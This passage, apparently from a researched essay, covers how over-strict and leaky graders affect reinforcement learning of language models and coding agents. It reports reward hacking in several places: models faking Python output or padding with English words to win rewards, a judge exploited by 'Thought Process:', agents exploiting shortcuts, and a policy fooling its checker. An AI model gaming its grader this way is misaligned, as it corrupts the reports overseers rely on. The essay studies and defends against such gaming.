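The first version of Rajan's paper put the share of vulnerable tasks at 28.6%, which was later revised to 22.4%. On three of the 14 tasks behind the original figure, the supposedly wrong patches turned out to be the human fix itself or to differ from it only trivially in wording. Any test that blocked those patches would have rejected the correct solution.

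Rajan also had a model write new tests to block the wrong patches, and ran each test on the human fix. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 rejected the fix, a defect rate of 61.9%. Rajan examined six tests from another run that also rejected the human fix and found ordinary mistakes, such as looking for a function in the wrong file or checking for the opposite of its documented behaviour. Such tests would reject both conventional and unconventional solutions.

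The tests covered only 11 tasks and all came from Claude Sonnet 4, which is now old, so the exact rate may not apply to current models. The more general finding is that using a second model to judge the new tests was a poor safeguard. When Rajan relied on that model alone, it approved 24 tests as blocking their target, but 14 of those rejected the human fix. It also reported 7 of 8 vulnerable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

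Running every new test on the human fix takes little effort and catches the worst mistakes, but it misses tests that accept only the human fix, such as one that demands `get_annotation`. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a project to strengthen the tests in SWE-bench Verified, told its test-writing model to avoid tests specific to the human fix. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* reports that when the project's researchers inspected the results, they still found new tests tied to particular behaviour of that fix in 53 of the 500 tasks. They revised or removed those tests. The strengthened tests then rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%. Without the inspection, they would probably have rejected some correct patches that differed from the human fix.

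To detect this kind of strictness, a designer needs other correct patches to run the tests on. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) provides an average of about 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches for each of 619 tasks. Rajan cites its finding that only 9.21% of test suites written by language models both accepted the correct patches and rejected the incorrect ones. However, *SWEPatchTest* labels a patch as correct if it passes the benchmark's official tests. Where those tests are too strict, it labels a correct but unconventional patch as incorrect, and counts a new test suite that accepts the patch as a failure.

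*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* avoids rejecting correct patches that differ from the human fix by having two language models judge the patches without seeing that fix or the tests. It made a task's tests stricter only if it had at least one other correct patch to check them against. The new tests rejected 264 of 484 wrong patches that had previously passed. But it did not change 81 tasks that accepted wrong patches, most often because the human fix was the only correct patch that passed, so there was no way to check whether stricter tests would still accept a different correct solution.

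## What over-strict rewards do to a model in training

When a grader rejects correct work during training, reinforcement learning makes the model less likely to repeat that work. The same rejection on a benchmark lowers the model's score but doesn't change the model.

### From grades to a training signal

Most of the experiments below use GRPO or a close variant. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, often eight, and the grader typically gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO then calculates an "advantage" for each answer:

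advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose two of the eight answers are correct. If the grader accepts both, each gets an advantage of about 1.73, and each of the six wrong answers gets −0.58. If the grader wrongly rejects one of the two, the accepted answer's advantage rises to 2.65, but the rejected one gets −0.38, the same as the wrong answers, so training pushes the model slightly away from a correct answer. If the grader rejects both, all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from this question.

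The same thing happens when the grader accepts all eight. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on this kind of training, advises developers to log the share of unanimous groups from the first step. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes a standard run on maths problems in which 58.8% of training steps produced groups with identical rewards. The figure rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. Many developers also add a term that keeps the model close to its starting point. This term still affects training on unanimous groups, but it carries no information about which answers are right.

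### When errors are random

Suppose the grader's mistakes are random, so that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is correct. A correct answer then earns an average reward of 1 minus the false negative rate, and a wrong answer earns an average equal to the false positive rate. The difference between the two is

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate.

GRPO compares each answer's reward with its group's average, so any reward that right and wrong answers earn equally often cancels out. The training signal that remains is proportional to J, the rate at which the grader accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. A grader whose only mistake is rejecting 40% of correct answers has a J of 0.6, and so does one whose only mistake is accepting 40% of wrong answers. The proportionality is less exact when GRPO also divides by the group's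 standard deviation.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive that over a whole training run, a model improves if J is above zero, drifts if J is zero, and gets worse if J is negative. When J is above zero, random errors only slow the improvement. With a J of 0.5, for instance, the model needs roughly twice as many steps as it would without errors.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and flipping the grader's verdicts at chosen rates, with five runs for each setting. The model scored about 12.8% on new problems before training. Accurate rewards raised its score to 20.8%, and a J of 0.7 raised it to 18.6%. At a J of zero the score ended at 13.4%, and at −0.1 it fell to 0.16%. The runs stopped after 1,410 steps, so they don't show whether the noisy runs would have caught up with more training.

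Models also tolerated a fair amount of random error in other experiments. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, sometimes reversed every test result for a group of programs. With 20% of groups reversed, Qwen3 8B ended within 1 point of its score under accurate rewards, and with 30% it lost about 2 points, though the margins of error allow for larger losses. Reversing the results of individual programs did more damage than reversing whole groups at the same rate.

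Tolerance for wrong rewards also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% under accurate rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, although J was still 0.4, a level at which the theory predicts only slower learning.

### Weak models and strong models

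Strictness might do more harm to a model that rarely succeeds, because a few rejections can remove every reward in a group. The following hypothetical calculation assumes groups of eight independent answers and a grader that randomly rejects 40% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones.

If the grader accepts each answer with probability q, the chance that a group of eight contains both accepted and rejected answers is 1 − q⁸ − (1 − q)⁸. Rejecting correct answers lowers q from 0.5 to 0.3 for a model that is right half the time, and from 0.05 to 0.03 for one that is right 5% of the time.

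| | Right half the time | Right 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed groups, perfect grader | 99.2% | 33.7% |
| Mixed groups, strict grader | 94.2% | 21.6% |
| Share of mixed groups lost | 5% | 36% |
| Share of total push towards correct answers lost | 37% | 38% |

The weaker model loses far more mixed groups, but the two models lose almost equally in the last row, which adds up the advantages that correct answers receive. The stronger model keeps nearly all its mixed groups, but many of them now include correct answers that the grader has marked wrong, so it learns less from each one. The weaker model has fewer mixed groups left, but those are nearly as useful as before.

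The number of mixed groups matters most to developers who use methods such as DAPO, which discards unanimous groups and samples more questions until it has enough mixed ones. These developers would have to sample about 56% more groups for the weaker model and 5% more for the stronger one.

The result also depends on the rejections being independent. Suppose instead that the checker rejects every correct answer to 40% of the questions, because it can't parse the form those answers take, and accepts every correct answer to the rest. Both models then lose 40% of their mixed groups. Real checkers seem to fall between these cases. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* estimates that eight answers carry about as much information about a checker's errors as 1.7 independent ones, given the correlation it measured in a small model's answers.

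A direct test would train a weaker and a stronger version of one model while wrongly rejecting the same share of correct answers from each. The evidence so far is indirect and mixed. Xu and colleagues followed models through training and found that, early on, a checker rejected every answer in the group for 50% of questions, although only 35% of questions had no correct answer. The gap narrowed as the models improved, as expected from the illustration. However, Huang and colleagues found that fixed rules reject a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, so the error rate itself may rise as a model improves.

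### Training with fewer wrongful rejections

Xu and colleagues found that 38.5% of one checker's rejections were wrong. They counted a rejected answer as correct only if two language models agreed that it was. When they checked 200 such answers by hand, they found one mistake. The most common cause of wrongful rejection was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by differences in formatting and notation.

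During one training run with Qwen2.5-7B, the checker rejected at least one correct answer to 46.7% of the questions.

To measure how much the rejections hurt training, Xu and colleagues trained the same model twice on 5,000 questions, once with the checker alone and once with an added small model that could overturn the checker's rejections.

| Test | Checker alone | With rejections repaired |
|---|---|---|
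| HardVerify-Math | 58.64% | 68.68% |
| MATH | 72.40% | 73.40% |
| AMC | 44.58% | 43.37% |
| Olympiad | 31.65% | 32.40% |
| Average | 51.82% | 54.46% |

Nearly all the average gain comes from HardVerify-Math, which Xu and colleagues built from questions whose answers checkers tend to misjudge. Without it, the average rises by only about 0.2 points. They also chose training questions on which the checker was known to reject correct answers, so the gain would probably be smaller with a typical training set.

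The other three tests may understate the benefit, though, because Xu and colleagues scored them with the original checker, whereas they graded HardVerify-Math with a language model. If the second model had learned to give correct answers in forms that the original checker rejects, the checker would have marked them wrong.

Huang and colleagues found a similar gain with a different checker and ordinary training questions. Adding a second check of rejected answers raised the average score on six maths benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3%, and further training did not close the gap. On general science, where the checker rejected over half of correct answers, the gain was 3.6 points. Wrongful rejections can therefore lower the level a model reaches, although the theory for random errors predicts only a delay.

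### When the grader always rejects the same thing

An answer checker that can't read a certain notation will reject every answer written in it, even correct ones. Because this error is systematic, a model can learn to avoid it by using another notation, which wouldn't help if the errors were random.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract long decimal numbers. A program could check these sums exactly, so the researchers could add errors to its verdicts and still measure the models' actual accuracy. In two settings, the grader's verdict depended on whether the answer used the code that opens a displayed equation.

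| What the grader did | Qwen, correct after training | OLMo, correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| Made no errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejected 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejected 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejected answers with the equation code | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejected answers without the equation code | 85.1% | 84.6% |

Qwen lost at most 1.5 points in any of these settings. OLMo did well under a ban on the equation code, but not under a requirement to use it. It also lost 13.5 points when the grader rejected half of all correct answers at random. OLMo started training with slightly lower accuracy than Qwen, but it is a larger model from a different developer. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that strictness hurts weaker models more.

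In a more extreme test, the grader rejected every answer that language-detection software classified as English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving at arithmetic. OLMo also ended up doing correct arithmetic, but it gamed the grader by inserting repetitive English words, which stopped the software from classifying its answers as English. The rule had nothing to do with arithmetic, but the models could earn rewards only by learning to get around it.

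A model can adapt this way only if the grader accepts some of its correct answers. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a grader rejects every answer in some domain, training there can at best plateau, because every answer earns the same reward. Their claim is not an experimental result, but it follows directly from how GRPO works. Likewise, a model would learn nothing from a coding task whose hidden test requires the name `get_annotation` if it never guessed that name.

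Systematic rejection could also reduce the variety of a model's correct work, but training may do this even with a perfect grader. In the theory of Rad and colleagues, correct approaches compete, and the one that was most common at the start eventually takes over. An unconventional approach would therefore tend to disappear even if the grader always accepted it. A strict grader makes this worse if it rejects that approach, and if it rejects the most common one, it can change which approach takes over.

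### The case for strict rewards

Developers who prefer strict graders argue that accepting wrong answers does more damage than rejecting correct ones. Rad and colleagues compared the two errors at the same J of 0.3, where J is the share of correct programs accepted minus the share of wrong ones accepted. The model reached 16.0% when trained with a grader that rejected 70% of correct programs and accepted no wrong ones, but only 14.6% with one that accepted 70% of wrong programs and rejected no correct ones.

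This difference may depend on how often the model succeeds. When most answers are wrong, a lenient grader rewards many wrong answers in each group, so the few correct ones hardly stand out. In groups of eight, on a question the model gets right 13% of the time, the strict grader reinforces correct answers about 25% more strongly than the lenient one. On a question it gets right 87% of the time, the lenient grader reinforces them more strongly by the same proportion. The model in this experiment failed most of the time throughout, which favoured the strict grader.

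In the arithmetic experiments, whether a strict or lenient grader worked better depended on the model. When Egashira and colleagues had the grader accept 50% of wrong answers at random, Qwen ended at 82.2%, slightly below the 84.1% it reached when the grader rejected 50% of correct ones. OLMo did better under the lenient grader, at 87.4%, than under the strict one, at 80.0%. Random errors alone are therefore not a reliable reason to prefer a strict grader.

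A better reason is that a model can learn to trigger some false positives. In another setting, Egashira and colleagues' grader accepted any answer that contained the word "python". Qwen ended with 0.6% of its sums correct and OLMo with 2.0%. The models had learned to write Python-like code, which they couldn't run, followed by a made-up result. When the accepted word was "Certainly", Qwen reached 64.3% and OLMo 54.3%. Saying "Certainly" doesn't interfere with arithmetic, so the models kept much of their skill, but once every answer earned a reward, the rewards gave no further incentive to improve.

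Nothing comparable happened with false negatives. A model that avoids a wrongful rejection still needs a correct answer to earn a reward, whereas exploiting a wrongful acceptance lets it earn one with a wrong answer.

Real graders have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", because the judge tended to accept it. With another judge, five of ten runs on a maths dataset collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

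Hardening a grader can help even if it only partly closes a loophole. When the word "python" earned an undeserved reward only half the time, the models stopped exploiting it and trained almost as well as they did with a perfect grader.

But partly tightening a grader can backfire. Egashira and colleagues also tested a grader that accepted any number within a certain distance above or below the right answer, then made it stricter by accepting errors on only one side. The stricter grader accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training but produced worse models, especially with OLMo. Their explanation is that errors on both sides roughly balance, whereas the one-sided rule steadily pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate.

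### Leaky and hardened code tests

The errors in those arithmetic experiments were artificial. Rajan audited coding benchmarks, found real tests that accept wrong programs, and named training on repaired and unrepaired tests as the next step. Zhang (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*.

Zhang trained a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP collection. Five runs used the original tests as the reward, about three per task, and five used automatically generated tests, about 105 per task. The two groups were otherwise the same, and each run lasted 400 steps. Zhang chose the main analyses in advance.

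The original, leaky tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training than the hardened tests. On tasks the models had not trained on, the runs with hardened tests ended only 0.20 points ahead, and according to the analysis, the true gap was probably at most 0.75 points. Both sets of runs improved on the starting model. Zhang scored both sets with the hardened tests, so the scoring did not favour the runs with leaky tests.

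The models received rewards for wrong programs but didn't learn to exploit this. The share of undeserved rewards was at its long-run level from the first steps and did not grow, even when Zhang extended training to 800 steps. The untrained model already produced the same kinds of wrong output.

This is very different from the collapse Egashira and colleagues produced with "python", probably because their grader accepted that one word as correct on every question. A leaky test usually accepts a particular wrong program for one task, so a model has no general trick to learn. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their survey that what matters most is whether a model can find an error and reproduce it. The largest model Zhang trained had about 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models, or models trained for longer, might find tricks that Zhang's did not.

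Zhang also examined all 2,821 rewarded programs in the main experiment that passed the original tests but failed the hardened ones. Only 48% were definitely wrong. Most of the rest failed for reasons such as tests that rejected correct code, inputs the task did not allow, or differences in convention that the task left open. In two other model families, the shares that were definitely wrong were 45% and 63%. The hardened tests would have denied all of these programs a reward, whether or not they were wrong, with almost no measurable gain in skill.

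## Ways to block gaming without rejecting honest work

Whether hardening an evaluation against gaming has to burden honest agents depends on what the designer changes. The designer can raise the passing standard, accept fewer forms of correct work, add a detector that can overturn a pass, or block the method used to game the evaluation.

### Four kinds of hardening

| Change | Example with an AI grader | Does it have to burden honest work? |
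|---|---|---|
| Raising the bar | Requiring 9 marks out of 10 instead of 7 | Yes, if any honest work scores between the two bars |
| Narrowing the accepted form | Accepting 0.5 but no longer 1/2 | Yes, if any honest work uses the excluded form |
| Adding a veto | A second model inspects work that has passed | Only through false alarms |
| Closing the route | Keeping the grader's files out of the agent's reach | No, unless honest work needs the same access |

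None of the first three changes can make acceptance easier for anyone. A veto without false alarms doesn't change which honest agents are accepted, but a higher bar rejects honest agents just below it, like Ada, Ben and Cora in the 50-to-60 example.

Restricting the form of answers burdens honest models much less if the task states the required form. If the task asks for a decimal, for example, the model only has to convert its answer.

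Closing a route makes gaming harder without changing what the rule accepts, so the designer may be able to relax the rule. For example, if gaming were twice as hard in the 50-to-60 example, the threshold would fall to 55, which Ada, Ben and Cora already meet. Similarly, Hu and colleagues found that both groups can be better off when nobody can game.

### Closing routes for AI agents

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models as agents on tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Every task could be solved honestly but also allowed shortcuts, which Thaman calls exploits. A program searched the record of each run for exploits, and a separate grader recomputed the answer to decide whether the agent had succeeded.

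Thaman then added four defences. They limited which files the agent could open, varied intermediate details between runs, protected the grader and made it read answers more strictly, and checked that the agent had carried out each step. Together they cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. Each defence alone left it between 3.8% and 5.2%. The success rate went from 83.2% to 82.8%, which was not a statistically significant change.

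An exploit can count as a success in these figures. Thaman scores the two separately and describes a run that was both, but does not report how many others were. This affects what happened to honest successes:

- If no exploits counted as successes, honest successes fell from 83.2% to 82.8%.
- If all of them did, honest successes rose from 76.7% to 82.0%.
- Honest successes stayed level if about 7% of exploits counted.

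The true share is probably well above 7%, because about a quarter of the exploits were a kind that tends to produce correct answers. So honest successes probably rose, as agents that could no longer take a shortcut did the work instead.

The experiment could still have missed a small drop in the success rate. Thaman's margin of error for the fall in exploits implies roughly 3,300 runs with the defences and 3,300 without them, if the runs were independent. With that many runs, the results would be compatible with a true drop of about 2 percentage points in the success rate.

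Besides closing routes to gaming, the defences narrowed the accepted form of answers by reading them strictly, and some of the step checks could reject an agent that did a step properly but in an unexpected way. Thaman gives the success rate only for all four defences together, so some may have lowered it by rejecting honest work while others raised it. Limiting file access, the clearest case of closing a route, reduced exploits to 4.1% by itself.

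Hardening an evaluation may encourage gaming if it makes honest work more difficult. In another part of the study, Thaman made harder versions of the tasks, in which the honest solution took more work but the shortcuts stayed the same. All 13 models exploited the harder versions more often, and the average rate rose from 4.6% to 9.2%.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found a much larger difference when the tests were faulty. It gave three coding agents 154 programming problems, nine of which had tests that could reject a valid solution. The agents gamed between 22% and 44% of those nine problems, compared with 0.7% to 2.1% of the others. Nine problems are too few for precise rates. The agents gamed them more often because the tests for some were so strict that an honest solution had almost no chance of passing, which left gaming as the only reliable way to pass.

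### False alarms from detectors

A veto rejects honest work when its detector mistakes that work for gaming. Gabor and colleagues asked several language models to judge whether submissions from two of the agents were attempts at gaming, then reviewed the flagged cases by hand. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 flagged one legitimate solution out of 290 submissions, because the code contained an adjustable setting. GPT-4.1 flagged no legitimate solutions. These are good results, but the whole set contained only 12 real cases of gaming, too few to rank the best judges.

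Another detector used held-out tests, which the agents could not see, and flagged any submission that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. On the problems with sound tests, it flagged four legitimate attempts by the three agents, each of which failed one held-out test. Some of these programs may have deserved to fail because they were too slow or missed an unusual case, but none was an attempt to game the tests.

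Thaman checked 50 of the runs the exploit detector had flagged and found three false alarms, all borderline. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) reports that 3.5% of harmless runs were unanimously flagged as gaming. A detector that needs only one vote to flag a run would flag at least as many.

When gaming is rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can reject more honest passes than gamed ones. Suppose a detector catches every gamed pass and wrongly vetoes 3.5% of honest ones. If 65 of 1,000 passes are gamed, it also rejects about 33 honest passes. If only 8 are gamed, it rejects about 35 honest passes. A designer who has already blocked the main ways to game an evaluation therefore needs a detector with a lower false-alarm rate to justify a veto.

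A designer can also train a judge to resist manipulation. In *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), a judge's weaknesses led five of ten training runs on a maths dataset to collapse. After further training on inputs known to fool it, the hardened judge wrongly accepted an average of 42 answers per run instead of 655, and no run collapsed in that way. Gupta and Joshi note that a fresh search still found inputs that fooled the hardened judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. These results do not measure how many correct answers the hardened judge rejected. A judge could reduce its wrongful acceptances by becoming harsher, so the results cannot settle whether this defence burdens honest work.

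### A second look at rejected answers

Designers can keep a strict rule and add a second check for the answers it rejects. In the hybrid checker that Huang and colleagues tested, a fixed rule grades every answer and a small language model reviews only the rejected ones, so the review can raise an answer's grade but not lower it.

The hybrid accepted about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers than the rule alone, and over 98% of the answers it accepted were correct. Training with it produced the 2.3-point gain in maths scores described earlier but took 25.7% longer. Gupta and Joshi report that the second look Xu and colleagues added to their checker took only 6% more time per step, but they point out that its rate of wrongful acceptance is unreported.

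That rate matters because rechecking rejected answers can also let wrong ones through. On the maths set that Huang and colleagues used for training, their small model recovered half of the correct answers that the rule had rejected, but 30% of the answers it let through were wrong. They also trained a version specifically to check answers. It was more accurate on a fixed collection of answers, but the model whose answers it graded during training learned to fool it, and the final maths score was only 0.6 points higher than with the rule alone.

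### Checks that every correct answer must pass

Another approach is to reject only answers that break a condition every correct answer must meet. If a puzzle says that each person owns a different pet, a solution that gives two people the same pet must be wrong, whatever method produced it. Passing this check doesn't prove that an answer is right. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* calls this one-sided verification and measures how well it works for two models.

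| Check | Rejected answers that were correct | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests for programs | 0% | 82–91% |
| Constraints in logic puzzles | 0% | 35–56% |
| A model looking for errors in its own maths | 2.6–4.2% | 9–13% |

The price is a large number of wrongful acceptances. Of the logic answers that passed, 73% to 78% were wrong.

The zeros come from how the checks are defined, not from inspecting rejected answers. A test with a fixed expected output is sure to accept every correct program only if no other output would be right. Gabor and colleagues' nine faulty problems came from LiveCodeBench, which is also one of the collections in the one-sided study, so even public tests may reject some correct programs.

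The paper's training method doesn't reward accepted answers, because so many of them are wrong. It makes rejected answers less likely and treats the correctness of accepted ones as unknown. It weights each rejection in proportion to the share of answers in its group that were accepted, so a group with no accepted answers has no effect on training.

Before training, the smaller of the two models solved an average of 46.9% of problems at least once in 16 attempts. This rose to 48.9% with GRPO and 52.9% with the new method. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, GRPO did much better when the model had only one attempt (37.2% compared with 26.9%), but the new method did better with 512 attempts (67.0% compared with 48.5%).

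These results suggest that the method preserves more variety in the model's solutions but makes any single attempt less reliable. The added variety might help unconventional correct solutions survive training, but the paper did not test this directly because it did not sort solutions by approach.

### Reviewing the tests as well as the answers

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that combines a veto with reviews of the tests. When a coding submission passes its tests, a judge model inspects the code for gaming. If it finds any, the submission earns the same reward as a failed attempt of equal length. Reflection AI updated the judge's criteria during training as its model found new ways to game.

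Other judges check for the opposite mistake, tests that are too strict. Before training, an "ambiguity judge" compares the tests with the information available to the agent, including the existing code and the instructions. Where practical, it also writes an alternative solution and runs the tests on it. This check could expose a test that requires the name `get_annotation`.

A "verifier-strength judge" looked for tests that were too weak. It listed what the task required before seeing the tests, then tried to write incomplete solutions that passed them. Reflection AI discarded tasks that failed either review. During training, other judges investigated tasks that no attempt had solved and checked whether hidden tests depended on assumptions the task did not support.

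These reviews make it less likely that Reflection AI will fix one error by increasing the other. But the company started with several million candidate tasks and could drop doubtful ones, whereas lenders and welfare offices can't drop an applicant just because their rule is unclear. Some of the discarded tasks may also have been fair but hard. In one group, the company removed tasks that a strong model repeatedly failed, while acknowledging that such failures don't prove a task faulty.

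For maths, Reflection AI made its checker recognise more notations, much as Xin's audit would suggest, and fixed a fault that had made it accept wrong answers. The company also limited answers to 200 characters, or to three times the length of the reference answer when that was long, so that a model could not hedge. Some questions didn't specify the units or precision, so 3.5 m/s and 3.51 m/s might both be reasonable answers. The company rewrote these questions to specify what it wanted.

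The pairing is a sensible design, but the report does not give the veto judge's false-alarm rate, so readers cannot tell how much correct work the judge rejected.

### A before-and-after audit

A designer can measure what a change costs by grading the same outputs before and after it. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* recommends checking stronger tests both for the faulty work they catch and for the valid alternatives they still accept. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. A full audit could combine these ideas:

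1. Collect outputs from several models, including correct solutions that differ from the reference and known attempts at gaming. Decide which are correct by a method that relies on neither version of the grader, such as expert review.
2. Run the old and new graders on all of them. For each grader, record the share of correct outputs it rejects and the share of wrong outputs it accepts.
3. Calculate both rates separately for easy and hard tasks, conventional and unconventional solutions, and weaker and stronger models.
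4. Repeat the audit on fresh outputs once models have had time to adapt to the new grader.

Even a small first step can reveal problems. When Rajan ran newly written tests on the human fix, most of them rejected it.

The third step matters because a low overall rate of wrongful rejection can hide a high rate for one kind of work, as it can with detectors of AI-written text. If 20 of 1,000 correct solutions are unconventional, a new grader could reject half of those 20 and add only 1 percentage point to the overall rate.

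The audit also gives a price for the change:

price = honest rejections added ÷ gamed acceptances prevented

A ratio of 0.1 means that the new grader rejects one more honest output for every ten gamed outputs it stops. The acceptable ratio depends on how much harm the gaming does. A developer might accept a higher ratio to stop a trick that a model can learn to use everywhere than to fix a test that wrongly accepts one particular program.

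For Thaman's benchmark, a rough calculation divides the fall in successes by the fall in exploits:

0.4 ÷ 5.7 ≈ 0.07

This is about one lost success for every 14 exploits prevented. If successes really fell by about 2 points, the ratio would be closer to one for every 2.5.

This calculation treats every exploit as a gamed acceptance and every lost success as an honest rejection. If more than 7% of exploits counted as successes, as seems likely, honest successes rose overall and the totals show no net loss of honest work. If hardly any did, the defences had few gamed acceptances to prevent, and the number of honest rejections per gamed acceptance prevented could be far above 0.07. The totals could also leave out some honest rejections, because new successes from agents that switched from shortcuts to honest work would offset them.

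A detector that Gabor and colleagues tested performed much worse. It flagged any change to the test files, which Google's Gemini agent sometimes deleted after passing the tests, apparently because it had learned to clean up. The detector flagged five or six correct solutions for this reason and found only one real case of interference with the tests. Using its flags as vetoes would therefore have rejected five or six correct solutions to block one case of gaming.

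Even that one real case ended in a correct solution. As a filter for wrong work, the detector would have rejected six or seven correct solutions without stopping any wrong one from being accepted. A grader doesn't need this veto if it runs each submission in a separate environment with its own copy of the tests, as Reflection AI's does, because nothing the agent does to the agent's copy can affect the result.
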